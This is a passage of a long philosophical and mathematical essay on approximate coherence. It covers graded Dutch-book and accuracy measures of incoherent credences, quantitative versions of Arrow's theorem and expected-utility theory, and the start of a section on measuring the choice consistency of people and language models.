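Julia Staffel (2015), in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, compared several families of measures and preferred a Dutch book measure that matches a measure of distance. The later form of this measure limits the stake on each ticket to $1 and takes the largest loss that a trader can then guarantee, which is 0.03 for the rain forecaster. This equals the smallest total change that would make the credences coherent, because a coherent pair must add up to 1 and this one adds up to 1.03. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, report that the equality holds for any set of unconditional credences, so we can calculate the agent's exposure to Dutch books without searching for the bets.

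Several coherent pairs are equally close by this measure. The agent could lower its credence in rain to 0.57, lower its credence in no rain to 0.40, or split the correction between them. If we square the changes before adding them, the only nearest pair is (0.585, 0.415), which lowers each credence by 0.015 and has a squared distance of 2 × 0.015² = 0.00045.

The choice of measure matters more when small errors accumulate. Suppose that exactly one of fifty suspects committed a theft, and that a detective with no evidence to single out any of them gives each a credence of 0.03 instead of 0.02. Each credence is only 0.01 too high, but together they add up to 1.5 instead of 1. She will pay 3 cents for a ticket worth $1 if a given suspect is guilty. If she buys one for each suspect, she pays $1.50 and gets back $1, losing 50 cents.

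| Measure | Rain forecaster | Detective |
|---|---|---|
| Sure loss divided by total stakes | 0.015 | 0.01 |
| Sure loss divided by the price paid | 0.029 | 0.33 |
| Largest sure loss with no stake above $1 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Squared distance to the nearest coherent credences | 0.00045 | 0.005 |

By the measure in the top row, the forecaster is more incoherent than the detective, but by the other three the detective is much more incoherent. In both examples, dividing by total stakes gives the correction that each credence needs, while limiting the stakes gives the sum of the corrections. An engineer who checks one credence at a time might want the first figure. The second is more useful to someone who has to act on all fifty credences at once, because each credence can be nearly right even when the whole set is far from coherent.

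In an abstract quoted in Improbable Research's *Measuring a person's incoherence* (2015), the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright argued that different reasons for measuring incoherence place conflicting constraints on the measure. He concluded that the degree of incoherence depends on the purpose of measuring it, and that no measure is absolute.

The result also depends on how we state the axioms. Someone who hasn't calculated the thousandth digit of π might give each of the ten possible digits a credence of 0.1. These credences add up to 1, and they are perfectly coherent if the second axiom covers only tautologies of propositional logic. If it covers every necessary truth, as some versions do, the right digit should have credence 1 and the other nine should have 0. The total correction is then 0.9 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.8, far more than the detective needs. Yet 0.1 seems the most reasonable credence for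 anyone who hasn't done the calculation. In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) propose using rates of incoherence as a guide to this kind of uncertainty about logic and mathematics, instead of treating incoherence only as a fault.

### Why approach an ideal that one can't reach

Checking that a large set of credences is coherent can require more calculation than any person could do. The philosopher Lyle Zynda argued in 1996 that coherence can still be an ideal for people despite this limit. He compared them to a machinist making a cylinder on a lathe. No lathe produces a perfect cylinder, but the machinist can use the specification to judge which parts are better, and it gives the manufacturer a reason to buy a better lathe. In the same way, people whose ability to reason improves should use it to become more coherent.

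A nearly round part fits a machine better than a lopsided one, so the analogy supports Zynda's argument only if credences also gain some benefit as they approach coherence. One candidate is a smaller possible loss from a Dutch book. Another is greater accuracy, which matters even to an agent that never bets.

A common way to score accuracy is to take the difference between each credence and the truth, with 1 for true and 0 for false, then square the differences and add them up. Lower scores mean greater accuracy.

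| Credences in rain and no rain | Squared error if it rains | Squared error if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.43 | 0.3449 | 0.6849 |
| 0.585, 0.415 | 0.34445 | 0.68445 |
| 0.57, 0.43 | 0.3698 | 0.6498 |

The nearest coherent pair has a squared error 0.00045 lower than the original pair's, whether or not it rains. The pair (0.57, 0.43) is also coherent, but it is less accurate than the original if it rains. So an agent can become less accurate by becoming perfectly coherent.

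Geometry explains the difference. If we plot credence in rain on the horizontal axis and credence in no rain on the vertical axis, the coherent pairs form a straight line from (1, 0), the correct credences if it rains, to (0, 1), the correct credences if it doesn't. The shortest route from (0.60, 0.43) to this line meets it at a right angle, at (0.585, 0.415). By Pythagoras's theorem, this move reduces the squared distance to each endpoint by the square of the route's length, which is 0.00045. A slanted route to the line may bring the agent closer to one endpoint but further from the other.

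De Bona and Staffel (2017), in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, generalised this result. They showed that if an agent moves its credences any part of the way along the direct path to the nearest coherent ones, it becomes both less incoherent and more accurate, whatever the truth turns out to be. The result applies to a finite set of claims and has these conditions:

- *Additivity.* The inaccuracy of a set of credences is the sum of the inaccuracies of its members.
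- *Continuity.* A small change in a credence makes only a small change in its score.
- *Strict propriety.* An agent with credence p in a claim expects p to score better than any other number.
- *Convexity.* The score of a credence midway between two others is no worse than the average of their scores.
- *A matching distance.* The measure that identifies the nearest coherent credences must come from the same score.

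Squared error meets all of these conditions. Convexity is the most controversial, because some otherwise respectable scores lack it.

De Bona and Staffel showed in 2018 that an agent can move closer to coherence in a way that both improves its accuracy and reduces its exposure to Dutch books. If the rain forecaster moves halfway to coherence, to (0.5925, 0.4225), its squared error falls by about 0.00034 whether or not it rains, and its largest sure loss with $1 tickets falls from 3 cents to 1.5 cents. Any mixture of coherent sets of credences is itself coherent, so moving halfway towards any coherent set at least halves the sure loss. Only some directions guarantee better accuracy, so an agent that can't become fully coherent has to move in one of those to be sure of both benefits.

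### Comparing two incoherent agents

De Bona and Staffel's result compares an agent with a corrected version of itself, so it doesn't imply that the less incoherent of two agents is the better one. Suppose a second forecaster has credence 0.90 in rain and 0.30 in no rain. The nearest coherent pair is (0.80, 0.20), at a squared distance of 0.02, so by this measure she is over forty times as incoherent as the first forecaster. But if it rains, she is the more accurate of the two, with a squared error of 0.10 against 0.3449. If it doesn't rain, she is less accurate, with 1.30 against 0.6849.

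De Bona and Staffel accept that being less incoherent is not equivalent to being more accurate. The philosopher Giacomo Molinari objected in *Synthese* in 2024 that this leaves Zynda's idea without enough support. We want to say that the first forecaster has done better than the second, but the theorem supports that judgement only if one pair of credences lies on the other's direct path to coherence.

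Molinari then proved a result that applies to every pair of agents. An agent's distance from coherence, as De Bona and Staffel measure it, equals the largest improvement in accuracy that switching to other credences would guarantee. The first forecaster is passing up a guaranteed improvement of 0.00045, and the second is passing up 0.02. The proof doesn't need convexity. So being more coherent is generally better if and only if it is better to pass up a smaller guaranteed improvement in accuracy.

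Molinari offers some support for that principle but doesn't claim to have established it. Suppose one person chooses an option although another is certain to be at least 90 units better, and a second person chooses an option although another is certain to be at least 1 unit better. The first person seems to have chosen worse, even though her option may turn out better than the second person's. This is plausible as a way of grading mistakes, but less plausible as a way of grading credences as a whole, because someone who gives a falsehood credence 0.99 and its negation 0.01 is passing up no guaranteed accuracy. Molinari claims only that missing less would be better "in some sense", and credences that are better in that sense can be much less accurate overall.

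### Credences as guides to action

Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, raises a similar objection to Dutch book exposure, arguing that it is a poor measure of how well credences guide action. His example is Joshua, who knows that a coin has a 20% chance of landing heads but has credence 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails.

Joshua's nearest coherent credences, measured by squared distance, are 0.5 and 0.5. Moving towards them guarantees him more accuracy and less exposure. But suppose he has to choose between two gambles.

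| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| F | 3 | 4 |
| G | −1 | 6 |

Given the true chances, F is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.8 on average, and G is worth 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 6 = 4.6, so G is the better choice. Someone should choose G if his credence in heads is below 1/3, or equivalently if his credence in tails is above 2/3. Joshua currently chooses G if he uses his credence in heads, but F if he uses his credence in tails. If he moves both credences to 0.5, he chooses F whichever he uses.

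Joshua could instead move towards 0.2 and 0.8. Going halfway there gives credences of 0.2 and 0.5, while going halfway to 0.5 and 0.5 gives 0.35 and 0.35. Both pairs halve his exposure, but by the known chances, the expected squared error is 0.41 for the first and 0.545 for the second. The first pair is less accurate than his original credences if the coin lands heads, so it doesn't guarantee an improvement. Joshua should still prefer it because he knows that heads is unlikely.

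Konek compares slightly incoherent credences of 0.2 and 0.794 with coherent credences of 0.5 and 0.5. Given the chances, the incoherent pair can be expected to guide Joshua at least as well as the coherent pair in every choice between two gambles on the coin, and better in some. How good a set of credences is depends mostly on how well it fits the evidence, so a small departure from coherence may matter very little by comparison.

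Staffel can answer part of this, because she offers a way of evaluating credences and says that it isn't a general guide to revising them. Moving directly towards the nearest coherent credences is reasonable for someone with no information that favours another direction, but Joshua does have such information. The philosopher James Joyce, who gave the accuracy argument for coherence in 1998, also used the example to stress that an agent needn't adopt the credences that dominate its own. The dominating credences show that the agent's are flawed, but a different set may be the best correction.

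Despite that reply, exposure still fails as a measure of practical value, so Konek proposes a replacement. For each decision an agent might face, we calculate how far the act that looks best given its credence falls short of the best act available. We then average the shortfalls, giving more weight to decisions that are more likely or more important. The philosopher Benjamin Levinstein likewise describes how averaging over possible decisions produces the kind of score philosophers use for accuracy. By this measure, incoherent credences are certain to lead to worse choices, on average, than some coherent alternative.

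With this measure, an agent whose scores for accuracy and guidance are similar enough can again find a step towards coherence that guarantees both benefits. Konek states precisely how similar the scores must be and proves the result for a claim and its negation. Squared error is similar enough to two other popular scores, the logarithmic and the spherical, but those two aren't similar enough to each other. For example, if an agent has credence 0.9 in a claim and 0.2 in its negation, and uses the spherical score for accuracy and the logarithmic one for guidance, no small step guarantees an improvement in both. Konek doesn't try to show that an agent's two scores must be similar, but his version avoids requiring them to be convex, which the spherical score isn't.

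### Learning from new evidence

So far, credences have changed only through deliberate correction. Boris Babic's *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* considers what happens when incoherent agents learn something. Babic finds the Dutch book argument for approaching coherence compelling and objects only to the accuracy argument. His principle is that if one agent is less incoherent than another, and both respond diligently to the same evidence, their ranking shouldn't reverse merely because of what the evidence turned out to be, since a judgement about rationality would otherwise depend on luck.

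In his example, agents A and B have opinions about θ, the chance that a coin will land tails. A spreads its credence over the possible values of θ in proportion to 1/(1 − θ), and B in proportion to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)). Each agent's total credence should be 1. To update on a toss, each agent multiplies its credence at every θ by the probability of the result, which is θ for tails and 1 − θ for heads.

| | A's total credence | B's total credence |
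|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | Infinite | π, about 3.14 |
| After tails | Infinite | π/2, about 1.57 |
| After heads | 1 | π/2, about 1.57 |

Neither agent controls the coin. Before the toss, A is further from coherence than B, and this remains true if the coin lands tails. If it lands heads, A's credence at each θ is (1 − θ)/(1 − θ) = 1, so A becomes perfectly coherent, B doesn't, and their ranking reverses.

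The example leaves out a step. Bayesian updating normally ends by rescaling the credences so that they add up to 1, and without this step a coherent agent can become incoherent too. If an agent gives every θ the same credence and these credences add up to 1, they add up to ½ after heads. Babic concedes this but argues that, while someone who cares only about perfect coherence can tell everyone to rescale, someone who wants to grade incoherent agents can't, because rescaling removes the incoherence that she wants to measure. A also can't rescale before the toss, because multiplying an infinite total by a finite number can't make it 1. Babic adds that statisticians often start from credences with an infinite total when they have little information.

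De Bona and Staffel reply by replacing the rule for updating. They evaluate an agent's credences together with its plans for revising them, and measure how much a trader could take from the agent with bets placed before and after it learns the evidence. An agent should choose the plan that adds least to this loss. The best plan is ordinary conditionalisation for a coherent agent, and a rule they call tolerant conditionalisation for an incoherent one.

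For example, Jane and Clara both have credence 0.4 that A and B are both true, 0.4 that B is true and A is false, 0.9 in B and 0.1 in its negation. They are incoherent, because their credences in the two ways B could be true add up to 0.8, not 0.9. If they learn that B is true, Jane plans to have credence 0.5 in A and Clara plans to have 0.3. Both would then be coherent, but Jane's plan fits their earlier view that A was equally likely to be true or false if B was true. The new rule is meant to capture that difference, which a measure of their final credences would miss.

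Tolerant conditionalisation avoids Babic's reversal because it produces coherent credences after learning. But agents who follow it then have no incoherence left to compare, which is close to the result he predicted. We can still compare their initial credences and their plans. Babic's example therefore shows more about applying the measures before and after an update designed for coherent agents than about the measures themselves.

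### Accurate methods that produce incoherent beliefs

Agents rarely edit their credences one set at a time, relying instead on general methods. In *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, Thorstad argues that the methods that produce the most accurate judgements are often not the most coherent ones. He first illustrates this with preferences. Someone who always buys the cheapest automatic car has transitive preferences but may end up with a very unsafe one. She could choose more sensibly by ignoring price differences below $1,000 and comparing safety ratings instead, though this rule can make her preferences intransitive.

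| Car | Price | Safety rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | $19,000 | 4 stars |
| B | $18,600 | 2.5 stars |
| C | $17,800 | 1 star |

She picks A over B and B over C, because in each pair the prices are close and the first car is safer. But she picks C over A, because C is $1,200 cheaper, so her preferences are circular even though she follows the better rule.

The same thing can happen with beliefs. To judge which of two cities is larger, a person might go through a list of clues, such as whether each city has an airport, and decide by the first clue that favours one of them. This method never produces circular judgments, but one unusual clue can mislead it. She could instead wait until one city is ahead by two clues before deciding. Suppose three cities score as follows, with higher scores suggesting a larger city.

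| Clue | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

City C leads A by two after the second clue, B leads C by two after the fourth, and A leads B by two after the fifth. Her three judgements therefore form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

Thorstad's second reason for the conflict is that no simple method works well everywhere. A person with many methods is more likely to have a suitable one for each problem, but the methods may give different answers to similar problems. Using a single method for everything would avoid these inconsistencies but lead to worse judgements.

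The circles prove that the improved methods can produce incoherence, but the claim that these methods are more accurate overall is empirical. He leaves a full study of the two-clue method to others, though he notes that simply counting all the clues often does about as well as a statistical regression. He also says that the conflict between accuracy and coherence is common but not universal. In *Accuracy and Coherence*, his summary for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, he describes it as arising "after a point", so improving a poor method may increase both accuracy and coherence at first.

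This doesn't contradict De Bona and Staffel. Once a method has produced incoherent credences, some direct correction would make them more accurate. But finding that correction takes time and computation, and a method that always produced coherent credences might start from worse ones. Their theorem compares sets of credences without counting the resources needed to reach them, whereas Thorstad compares the methods that an agent with limited resources could use.

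### When some faults can't be corrected

The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster gave a more general reason for caution in their 1956 theory of second best. If a system can't satisfy one of the conditions for an optimum, satisfying as many of the others as possible may make things worse. For example, economists usually want governments to break up monopolies and tax pollution. But if a government can't tax pollution, breaking up a polluting monopoly may do harm, because competing firms will produce more and pollute more.

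Credences can behave in the same way. Suppose the evidence supports a 57% chance of rain, but a forecaster's credence in rain is fixed at 0.60, perhaps because it comes from a component the forecaster can't access. Its credence in no rain is 0.43, which matches the evidence. The forecaster can make its credences coherent only by lowering 0.43 to 0.40, which raises its expected squared error by 0.03² = 0.0009. It therefore does better by remaining incoherent.

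Babic considers a defender of approximate coherence who uses the theory of second best to excuse incoherent agents from Bayesian updating. He replies that this excuse conflicts with the defender's own view that imperfect agents do better by being closer to the ideal. That is a fair reply to someone who holds the view, but it gives nobody else a reason to accept the view.

De Bona and Staffel's theorem avoids the difficulty only because it lets the agent adjust every credence along the direct path. If the forecaster can change only its credence that it won't rain, lowering that credence improves accuracy if it rains and reduces accuracy if it doesn't, and raising it does the reverse. No change is guaranteed to improve accuracy, so the forecaster has to use its evidence about the weather to decide.

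## Finding a version of the theorem that tolerates small failures

Habryka's analogy used Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem about voting. Real elections may not meet its assumptions, yet nobody concludes that there are no voting impossibility theorems. Whether the comparison helps the coherence argument depends on why Arrow's theorem still matters when its assumptions fail.

If a theorem's hypothesis is slightly false, its conclusion may be nearly true or badly wrong. A marble at the bottom of a bowl stays there, and one placed a millimetre away stays close to the bottom. A marble balanced on the exact top of a dome also stays there, but one placed a millimetre away rolls off.

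To find out which case we are in, we can look for an approximate version of the theorem. This would show that if H fails by at most ε, then C fails by at most a stated amount that shrinks to zero as ε does. Graded Dutch books give a result of this kind for credences. If an approximate version exists, we can relax the idealisation gradually, but we still have to check that the agent's failures are small enough for the bound to be informative.

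### Arrow's theorem with rare failures

Arrow's theorem is about rules that combine voters' rankings of three or more candidates into one ranking for the group. Mossel (2009), in *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem*, states it with three conditions:

- *Transitivity.* If the group ranks A above B and B above C, it ranks A above C.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* How the group ranks A against B depends only on how each voter ranks A against B.
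- *Unanimity.* If every voter ranks A above B, so does the group.

Only a dictatorship, which copies one voter's ranking, meets all three conditions for every possible set of ballots. Majority voting between pairs of candidates violates transitivity but meets the other two. If three voters submit the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

Suppose we ask only that transitivity hold nearly always. Three candidates can be ranked in six ways, so n voters can submit 6ⁿ different sets of ballots, and the exact theorem guarantees only that at least one of them gives a circular result. With ten voters, that is one in about 60 million. Arrow's theorem therefore doesn't rule out a fair rule that produces circular results too rarely to matter.

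Gil Kalai ruled this out for an important class of rules. In *A Fourier-theoretic perspective on the Condorcet paradox and Arrow's theorem*, Kalai (2002) derived a formula for the probability that the group's ranking is free of circles. His result, as Mossel states it, assumes three candidates, independence of irrelevant alternatives, voters who each pick a ranking at random, and a balanced rule, meaning that each candidate has an even chance of beating each of the others. Under these assumptions, there is a constant K such that if the probability of a circle is below ε, the rule differs from some dictatorship with probability below Kε.

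Mossel extended this to any number of candidates and to unbalanced rules. Such a rule can also avoid circles by fixing part of the result in advance, for example by always putting the same candidate first. Mossel proved that any rule that rarely produces circles must be close to either a dictatorship or a rule that fixes part of the result.

However, the bound is extremely weak. It guarantees that a rule for three candidates agrees with one of these in more than 91% of elections only if the probability of a circle is below exp(−C · 10⁴²), where C is an unspecified positive constant. Mossel expects the true requirement to be much milder. The theorem establishes that Arrow's conclusion survives rare failures of transitivity, but nobody could use its numbers to assess an actual voting rule.

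Unlike Arrow's theorem, these results need an assumption about how likely each set of ballots is, because "rarely" has no meaning without one. Kalai assumes that voters choose independently and that all rankings are equally likely. Mossel assumes independence too, but also allows some unequal probabilities, provided that every ranking is possible and as likely as its reverse.

Real voters influence one another, so Koehler and Mossel (2020), in *A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem*, studied a model in which a parameter β sets how strongly voters tend to agree. With many independent voters (β = 0), majority voting among three candidates produces a circle about 8.8% of the time. By their formula, this falls to about 4% at β = 0.5 and to zero at β = 0.75. The approximate version of Arrow's theorem still holds with some dependence between voters, as long as β is below 0.75. It fails above 0.75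 because majority voting is nothing like a dictatorship, yet its chance of producing a circle shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows.

Conditions other than transitivity can also fail slightly. Falik and Friedgut (2012), in *Between Arrow and Gibbard-Satterthwaite; A representation theoretic approach*, require a transitive result but allow small violations of a variant of independence, on which a candidate's place in the group's ranking depends only on the places that voters give that candidate. If violations occur at a rate below ε, the rule differs from a dictatorial or constant one in at most a fraction Cm⁸ε of elections, where m is the number of candidates and C is a fixed number. A rule counts as dictatorial even if it rearranges the dictator's ranking in a fixed way.

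*Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) contains a version for groups that leave some pairs unranked, which is closer to the dispute over completeness. It requires the group's strict preferences to be negatively transitive: if the group doesn't prefer A to B and doesn't prefer B to C, it doesn't prefer A to C. Preferential gaps violate this condition. The owner who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and her wedding album doesn't prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album, and doesn't prefer the album to the egg, but she does prefer the egg plus a dollar to the egg. The proof replaces every unranked pair with a tie, which works only if gaps behave like indifference. So this version nominally drops completeness but still excludes the gaps Thornley has in mind.

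Arrow's theorem remains relevant to imperfect rules because mathematicians proved these further results, beginning half a century after the original. Habryka's comparison gives us a reason to look for similar results about coherence, but it can't replace them. It also doesn't show that a theorem still applies when its assumptions fail badly. One reader replied to him that someone who knows of approval voting, in which voters mark every candidate they find acceptable, can reasonably ask whether Arrow's assumptions apply to it. Approval ballots aren't rankings, so approval voting falls outside the theorem altogether.

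### Agreement without perfect reasoning

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two agents can't agree to disagree if they have a common prior and update by conditionalisation. Having a common prior means that they would have the same credences if they had the same information. If such agents' credences in a claim are common knowledge, then those credences are equal, even if the agents have different evidence. Common knowledge here means that each agent knows both credences, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

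Common knowledge is an idealisation that we can relax. In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson replaced it with a conversation of limited length. Two agents with a common prior who exchange on the order of 1/ε² bits will, with high probability, agree to within ε, however much each of them knows. On the order of 100 bits is enough for agreement to within 0.1, and 10,000 for agreement to within 0.01.

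Aaronson also showed that agents with limited computing power can imitate such a conversation so well that nobody could tell them from perfect Bayesians. The time this takes is exponential in 1/ε⁶, though not in the amount the agents know. Since 1/ε⁶ is already a million when ε is 0.1, no real agent could do the computation, and the result relaxes the idealisation only in theory.

The economist Robin Hanson's 2003 paper *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* considers agents that would like to be Bayesians with a common prior but make mistakes because they can't do all the calculations. Suppose they agree that their estimates meet some easily checked consistency conditions. Then they can agree to disagree about a question only if they also agree to disagree, to a similar degree, about an average error that doesn't depend on the state of the world. Two engineers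 who knowingly persist in different estimates of a bridge's strength can't blame the difference entirely on their private measurements, because they must also disagree about how error-prone their reasoning is. Hanson's result explains disagreement between imperfect reasoners but doesn't limit how large it can be.

Aaronson and Hanson both keep the assumption of a common prior. If one agent starts with a credence of 0.9 in a claim and another with 0.1, and neither ever gets relevant evidence, no amount of discussion or perfect calculation will bring them closer. In *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, the economist Nascimento (2025) cites work by Ziv Hellman and Miklós Pintér that measures departures from a common prior by what the agents could expect to gain from betting with each other. If the first agent pays the second 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true,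 each expects to gain 40 cents. With starting credences of 0.51 and 0.49, each would expect to gain only a cent. So we can relax this assumption gradually too, but that doesn't help people whose starting points are far apart.

### No free lunch

The "no free lunch" theorems that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997 depend much more heavily on an idealisation. They show that all methods of searching for good solutions to a problem perform equally well if they never check the same place twice and their performance is averaged over all possible problems with equal weight.

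Suppose each of three boxes in a row either contains a prize or is empty, which allows eight arrangements. If all eight are equally likely, each box has a 50% chance of containing a prize, and opening one gives us no information about the others. Now suppose an empty box is never to the right of a full one, which leaves four arrangements. If these are equally likely, the right-hand box contains a prize 75% of the time and the left-hand box only 25% of the time, so our chance of finding a prize on the first try depends on which box we open.

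The theorem tolerates small departures from equal weighting. If those four arrangements have a probability of 13% each and the other four 12% each, the right-hand box contains a prize 51% of the time and the left-hand box 49%. But real problems are far from an even mixture of all possible problems. Search methods work by exploiting regularities in real problems, such as the tendency of similar solutions to be about equally good. Anyone who cites the theorem to show that no method can be good at most real problems is applying an approximate version far outside the range where its bound is useful.

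### Approximate versions of expected-utility theory

People's choices between Allais's gambles violate the independence axiom. The economists Chambers and Echenique (2025) show in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* that this axiom can be relaxed gradually. In their version of the puzzle, most people prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but when both chances are divided by four, they prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. In a model fitted to people's choices, raising the 25% to 27% is enough to make them prefer the $3,000 gamble again, so the violation is small when measured in probabilities.

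The relaxed axiom, ε-independence, applies when an agent is indifferent between two lotteries and we mix the same third lottery into both. To keep the agent indifferent, we may have to mix in different proportions, but they differ by less than ε.

Chambers and Echenique prove that if an agent's preferences over lotteries with m prizes satisfy ε-independence, and are complete, transitive and continuous, then there are two functions u and ℓ, both running from 0 to 1. The function u represents the agent's actual preferences, ℓ is an expected-utility function, and for every lottery X,

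|u(X) − ℓ(X)| < m²ε.

With four prizes and ε = 0.01, the functions differ by less than 0.16. So if ℓ(X) is at least 0.32 higher than ℓ(Y), the agent prefers X. With ten prizes, the bound is 1, which is no constraint because both functions take values between 0 and 1.

A related axiom gives a better bound. Let the value of a lottery be the probability p at which the agent finds it exactly as good as a chance p of the best prize and the worst prize otherwise. Suppose that the value of a mixture always differs by less than ε from the weighted average of the values of its parts. If the best and worst lotteries are sure prizes, and a higher chance of the best prize is always better, then u and ℓ differ by less than (k − 1)ε on a lottery with k possible prizes, where k is at least 2, so the total number of prizes no longer matters. This bound is useful for the simple gambles used in experiments,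 but if an action has a million possible outcomes, it implies nothing unless ε is around a millionth or smaller.

The size of the stakes can also matter. For agents that choose between bets on uncertain events, Chambers and Echenique show that if violations of independence never exceed ε dollars, the agent values every bet to within 2ε dollars of its expected value under some set of credences. Suppose an agent thinks the chance of rain is between 40% and 60%, and values each bet by the least favourable chance in that range. A ticket that pays $1 if it rains is worth 40 cents to the agent, and so is a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. Independence requires a combination of half of each ticket to be worth 40 cents too, but the combination pays 50 cents whether or not it rains, so the violation is 10 cents. With tickets for $1 million, the violation is $100,000. Because the violations grow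 with the stakes, no fixed ε bounds them all, and the theorem doesn't apply to this agent, even if its behaviour looks reasonable when the stakes are small.

These theorems relax independence and keep the other three axioms exact. To relax completeness instead, we can use the set of utility functions from Dubra and colleagues' theorem, which assumes the other axioms hold exactly. If no two functions in the set differ by more than w on any prize, the agent prefers X to Y whenever the average of the functions rates X more than 2w higher than Y.

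Near-transitivity is enough for a simple approximate version of the theorem in Shah's setting, where A(w, v) is the amount an agent would pay to move from world w to world v. Suppose that the price of moving back is always −A(w, v), and that the total price of any round trip through three worlds is between −ε and ε. Let u(v) be the price of moving to v from a fixed base world, which can be any world. A trip from the base to w, then to v, then back to the base has a total price of u(w) + A(w, v) − u(v), so A(w, v) differs from u(v) − u(w) by at most ε. This makes u a nearly correct utility function for the agent, but only over worlds, not lotteries, and only because the agent can put a price on every move.

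None of these results covers the general case of an agent that slightly violates all four axioms at once. Economists have also measured how far people's choices depart from any consistent ranking, but Chambers and Echenique point out that this work doesn't formally connect a small departure with a nearby utility function. Theorems that build on expected utility don't fill the gap either. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if a planner and the members of a group all maximise expected utility, and the planner respects their unanimous preferences, the planner's utility is a weighted sum of theirs, plus a constant. Nascimento shows that if the planner may rate option A up to ε below option B when nobody in the group prefers B to A, the planner's utility is still within ε/2 of such a sum. The bound is excellent, but the result still assumes that the planner and every member of the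 group maximise expected utility exactly.

### When satisfying the axioms costs too much

An approximate version of the theorem is useful only for agents that nearly satisfy the axioms, and an agent with limited computation may have good reason not to come that close. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that rational choice is an implausible model of people because many of the problems people face are too hard to solve optimally. They cite *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2022) by the economist Modibo Camara, which makes the point more precise.

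Camara assumes that an agent's choices must be tractable, meaning roughly that the agent can compute them in a reasonable time even when it faces many decisions together. Given standard conjectures about which problems are hard for computers, an agent that meets this requirement and satisfies the expected-utility axioms must behave as if it split its decisions into smaller groups and settled each group separately. An agent can sometimes do better by using a shortcut that violates the axioms.

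For example, suppose a farmer has ten cameras and wants to watch as many fields as possible. Ten sites overlook the same four fields, and ten others overlook three fields each, with no overlap. If he scores each site separately and picks the ten highest scores, his choices fit a utility function, but he watches only four fields. If he places one camera at a time, always choosing the site that adds the most new fields, he watches 4 + 9 × 3 = 31 fields.

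Placing cameras one at a time can lead to inconsistent choices. Suppose he has two cameras, and site A overlooks fields 1 to 4, site B overlooks fields 1, 2 and 5, and site C overlooks fields 3, 4 and 6. He takes A first because it covers the most, then adds B, for a total of five fields. But if he had to choose between just two pairs, A and B or B and C, he would count the fields and take B and C, which cover six. No ranking of the pairs fits both choices. Checking every combination would avoid the inconsistency, but with hundreds of sites and cameras that would take far too long.

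The farmer's shortcut resembles Thorstad's accurate but incoherent methods of judgement. Camara also shows that even the best tractable method that satisfies the axioms can do worse than one that violates them. So an agent with somewhat less than the unlimited computing power the theory assumes need not behave almost like an expected-utility maximiser. It may do better by violating the axioms substantially.

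Other theorems avoid this difficulty by assuming that an agent performs well rather than that it satisfies axioms. Levine describes one by the AI researchers Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. An agent faces many altered versions of its environment, is told what has changed each time, and always comes within δ of the best achievable utility. For almost all environments of the kind they consider, someone who knows the agent's utility function can then use its choices to work out an approximate causal model of the environment. The model is exact when δ is zero, and for small δ its error grows in proportion to δ.

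Levine's medical example illustrates the method. A hidden condition determines which of two treatments works. Suppose the first cures 60% of patients who have the condition and nobody else, and the second cures 40% of those who don't have it. If we raise the share of patients with the condition, a perfect agent switches to the first treatment at 40%, where both cure 24% of all patients. We can infer from the switch that the first treatment's cure rate is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times the second's. An agent that may fall short by up to one percentage point could switch anywhere between 39% and 41%, so we would infer a ratio between about 1.44 and 1.56.

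An agent that relies on inconsistent shortcuts can meet this theorem's condition if its results are good enough. But the theorem takes the agent's utility function as given and recovers only the agent's model of the world, so it can't support the claim that capable agents will have a utility function.

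## Measuring the coherence of people and language models

To apply an approximate theorem to a real agent, we have to measure how closely its preferences satisfy the axioms, but we usually see only its choices. Economists score the consistency of people's choices using records of what they buy, and researchers have since applied these methods to language models. The scores measure how well some complete ranking fits the choices, but a good fit doesn't show that the agent has such a ranking.

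### Two ways to grade a shopper

Suppose a shopper spends $10 on fruit on each of two days. On Monday an apple costs $1 and an orange $2, and she buys 2 apples and 4 oranges. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys 4 apples and 2 oranges. On each day, the other day's bundle would have cost only $8.

No utility function that assigns higher utility to more fruit fits both purchases. Let (2, 4) stand for 2 apples and 4 oranges. On Monday she chose (2, 4) when she could have had (4, 3), which is Tuesday's bundle plus an orange. On Tuesday she chose (4, 2) when she could have had (3, 4), which is Monday's bundle plus an apple. If her choices express preferences, then (2, 4) ≽ (4, 3) ≻ (4, 2) ≽ (3, 4) ≻ (2, 4), so she prefers Monday's bundle to itself.

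For longer records, economists use the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). It forbids any chain of purchases in which, at each purchase before the last, the shopper could have afforded the next bundle instead, and at the last, she could have bought the first bundle for less than she spent. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite record of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if it fits some utility function that assigns higher utility to having more.

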